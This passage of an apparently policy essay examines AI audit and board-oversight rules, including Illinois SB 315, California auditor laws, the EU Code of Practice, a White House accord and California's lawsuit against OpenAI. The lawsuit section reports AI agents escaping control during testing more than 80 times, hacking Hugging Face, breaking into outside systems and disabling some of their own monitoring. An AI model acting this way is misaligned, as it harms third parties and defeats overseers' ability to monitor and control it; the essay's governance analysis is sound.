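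Illinois became the first state to require regular audits of frontier AI companies when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from January 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and the audit report must explain every departure from the law and recommend improvements.

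Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. Customers and investors would therefore learn about a finding even if the board wanted to hide it. In the cyber filter example, they could have read that the company released a retrained filter without the required test.

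Levi and colleagues describe no duty to put the audit report before the board, carry out its recommendations, or explain a refusal, so readers of the report would not learn what the directors thought about it. The auditors will also judge companies largely by the companies' own standards, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes, so a company with a vague framework will pass easily. TechNet, an industry group, worries instead that auditors will have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News. A detailed outside standard would reduce both problems.

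Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law. At the current pace, each company will release three or four more major models before the first audit is due to begin. Congress could also override the law before then. The White House proposed a framework that would pre-empt state AI laws, but it had not been enacted by July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

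Two California laws signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. From 2029, people who audit AI companies' compliance with Californian law must register with the state. They may not check their own earlier work, assign staff who were responsible for the subject being audited at the company in the past 12 months, or have interests that would impair their objectivity. These details come from Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The governor has since ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and is considering placing approved auditors inside frontier companies.

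An audit can also reduce a company's legal liability under one of these laws. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it comes close to what Brundage and colleagues warned about, which is legal protection in exchange for shallow audits. The arrangement's value will depend on how strict the auditors are. The Business Software Alliance had a different objection, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It feared that California would create its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

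### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

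Commitment 8 of that chapter comes closer than the American laws to requiring internal audit. The standard way to meet it is to have a board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversee systemic risk. The company also makes someone, such as a chief audit executive, responsible for assurance, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent". That person tells the board or the independent body whether the company's risk assessments and safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't mention internal audit, so OpenAI may be relying on the word "equivalent".

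The Code requires the company to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, and to hold the model back if they are not. It doesn't tell directors how to answer a critical report. The company also chooses the criteria for acceptable risk, so in the cyber filter example, management could have argued that the risk met them.

Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate a model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched early enough and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could become important because so few people have the skills.

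The company sends its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. The public gets summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks, so the AI Office may know much more than customers do about how a company responded to a finding. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

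### Promises to the White House and to attorneys general

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the clearest of these texts about what a board should do. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It is one page long and asks for four layers of control:

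1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks whether this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports from both and is responsible for making sure the company fixes what they find.

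Under these terms, the auditors' paper in the cyber filter example would have gone to a committee that had promised to make sure the filter was tested. The second layer is less well designed, because a team that both checks the controls and arranges the repairs may end up checking its own repairs. Internal auditors stay out of management decisions for this reason.

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Nobody has to publish the reports or the committee's answers. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it directly. A company that signs in public and then never sets up the committee could still face a claim that it misled people, and California is already suing OpenAI over its safety promises.

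OpenAI's agreement of October 2025 is more binding because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had leverage. They could have complicated or stopped the company's reorganisation, as The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) explained the month before. The agreement contains the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. The Delaware terms also let the committee's chair attend the for-profit company's board meetings as an observer.

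These terms give the committee power to act on a finding but set no deadline for telling it about one. The committee doesn't have to explain a decision to let a launch go ahead. The attorneys general can ask questions and, if they dislike the answers, go to court. Most companies have no regulator with this kind of power over their safety committee, and no other frontier AI company is known to have made a similar agreement.

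### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants include the for-profit company and the OpenAI Foundation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The Foundation is a charity, and its committee can halt OpenAI's models.

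The state makes two claims, both under laws much older than SB 53:

- Unfair competition. California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission.
- Public nuisance. This is conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

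The plaintiff in the nuisance claim asks the court to count all of the harm, including harm to outsiders. A selfish board ignores most of the harm to outsiders when it decides.

Bonta alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, while assuring the public that it kept the tests under strict control. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according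 to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

No court has ruled on any of this, but some of the facts seem to come from OpenAI itself. By the state's account, the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. These were not 80 cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial. NPR also reports that OpenAI admitted after the breach that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

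The two employees' e-mails about monitoring could be valuable evidence that the harm was foreseeable. None of these news reports mentions an allegation that the board knew about the warnings, but if the case goes far enough, the state may be able to demand board papers, much as Musk's lawsuit brought out private messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His first point has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into outside systems, but it doesn't address the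 allegation that OpenAI misled the public.

The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct and to pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It also wants the court to order better monitoring and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). In September 2025, when Bonta was pressing OpenAI about ChatGPT's effects on children, he had left the choice of remedies to the company, saying, "We leave it to them for the how."

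### The fines are small beside a delayed launch

A fine can enter the decision rule in the same way as a loss of reputation. Let F be the fine and q the chance that the company has to pay it if it refuses the recommendation. A selfish board then agrees to the fix if

Δp × L × s + R + q × F > C

In the invented example, if the loss of reputation (R) is zero, the expected fine must exceed $1.25 billion to change the decision. The table uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion to show how large each penalty would be for a leading company.

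| Law | Maximum penalty | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | What it would take to reach $1.25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes | 1,250 violations |
| RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 8 minutes, then 24 | 418 violations |
| Unfair competition law, with two defendants | $5,000 per violation | Under 3 seconds | 250,000 violations |
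| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's turnover | About 11 days | A 62% chance of the maximum fine |

The state fines would make almost no difference to a board that cared only about money. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations. If a court counted each day a company sold an untested filter as a violation, the fines for three months would total about $90 million, which is still far too little to influence such a board.

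The European fine can be much larger, up to 3% of a year's turnover, or about 11 days' sales. For Anthropic, the maximum would be $2 billion if its sales had run at the third-quarter rate for the whole previous year. A fast-growing company would owe less than 11 days of its current sales, because the fine is based on the previous year's lower sales. The Commission may also fine well below the maximum, especially in its first cases. If a competitor's lead raised the cost of the delay to $10 billion, even a certain fine of $2 billion would be too small to make delaying the cheaper choice.

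In California's lawsuit, the total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, and both defendants paid, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting misleading statements can produce a much larger total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of pieces of misleading marketing for its pelvic mesh implants.

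The court's orders could matter more than any money it makes OpenAI pay. OpenAI has voluntarily accepted the extra computing that better monitoring requires, and could stop the monitoring when a competitor gets close to catching up. If a judge had ordered the monitoring, OpenAI would need the court's permission to stop. An order to halt testing until the safeguards were ready would cost the company about as much as the delay its board refused.

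### Does any of this amount to more than paperwork?

A sceptical director might say that these laws mostly create documents. A company can meet SB 53's quarterly rule by adding a file to the board papers, and directors can meet their own obligations by attending meetings. The boards of Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank already had risk reports and committee meetings, and more documents would not obviously have helped either bank. Preparing them also takes up time that safety staff could spend testing models.

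This objection is right about the immediate effect. None of these texts clearly requires directors to make sure the company fixes the problems an audit finds, except for the White House accord, which nobody can enforce.

But dated documents can matter years later. Shareholders suing in Delaware can rarely obtain a warning that stays in an executive's inbox. If an employee sends the same warning through the anonymous process, it becomes board material under SB 53, and shareholders have a better chance of obtaining it. A director who received the warning can't later claim not to have known about it. Illinois will require companies to keep audit reports for years after a model's retirement, and California's auditors will have to keep theirs for at least ten years. Many directors sit on several boards and care about their reputations, so the prospect of explaining these records in court may influence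 them more than a $1 million fine on the company.

Records can also make companies more secretive. California built part of its case on OpenAI's own disclosures, including a report that its agents had disabled some of their monitoring. Lawyers at other companies may therefore advise executives to disclose less and to brief directors orally, as OpenAI's lawyers did with the results of the WilmerHale investigation.

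The state could reduce this problem by making more disclosures mandatory. If SB 53 required companies to report every serious loss of control, whether or not it injured anyone, staying quiet would be illegal, and companies that reported incidents would stand out less.
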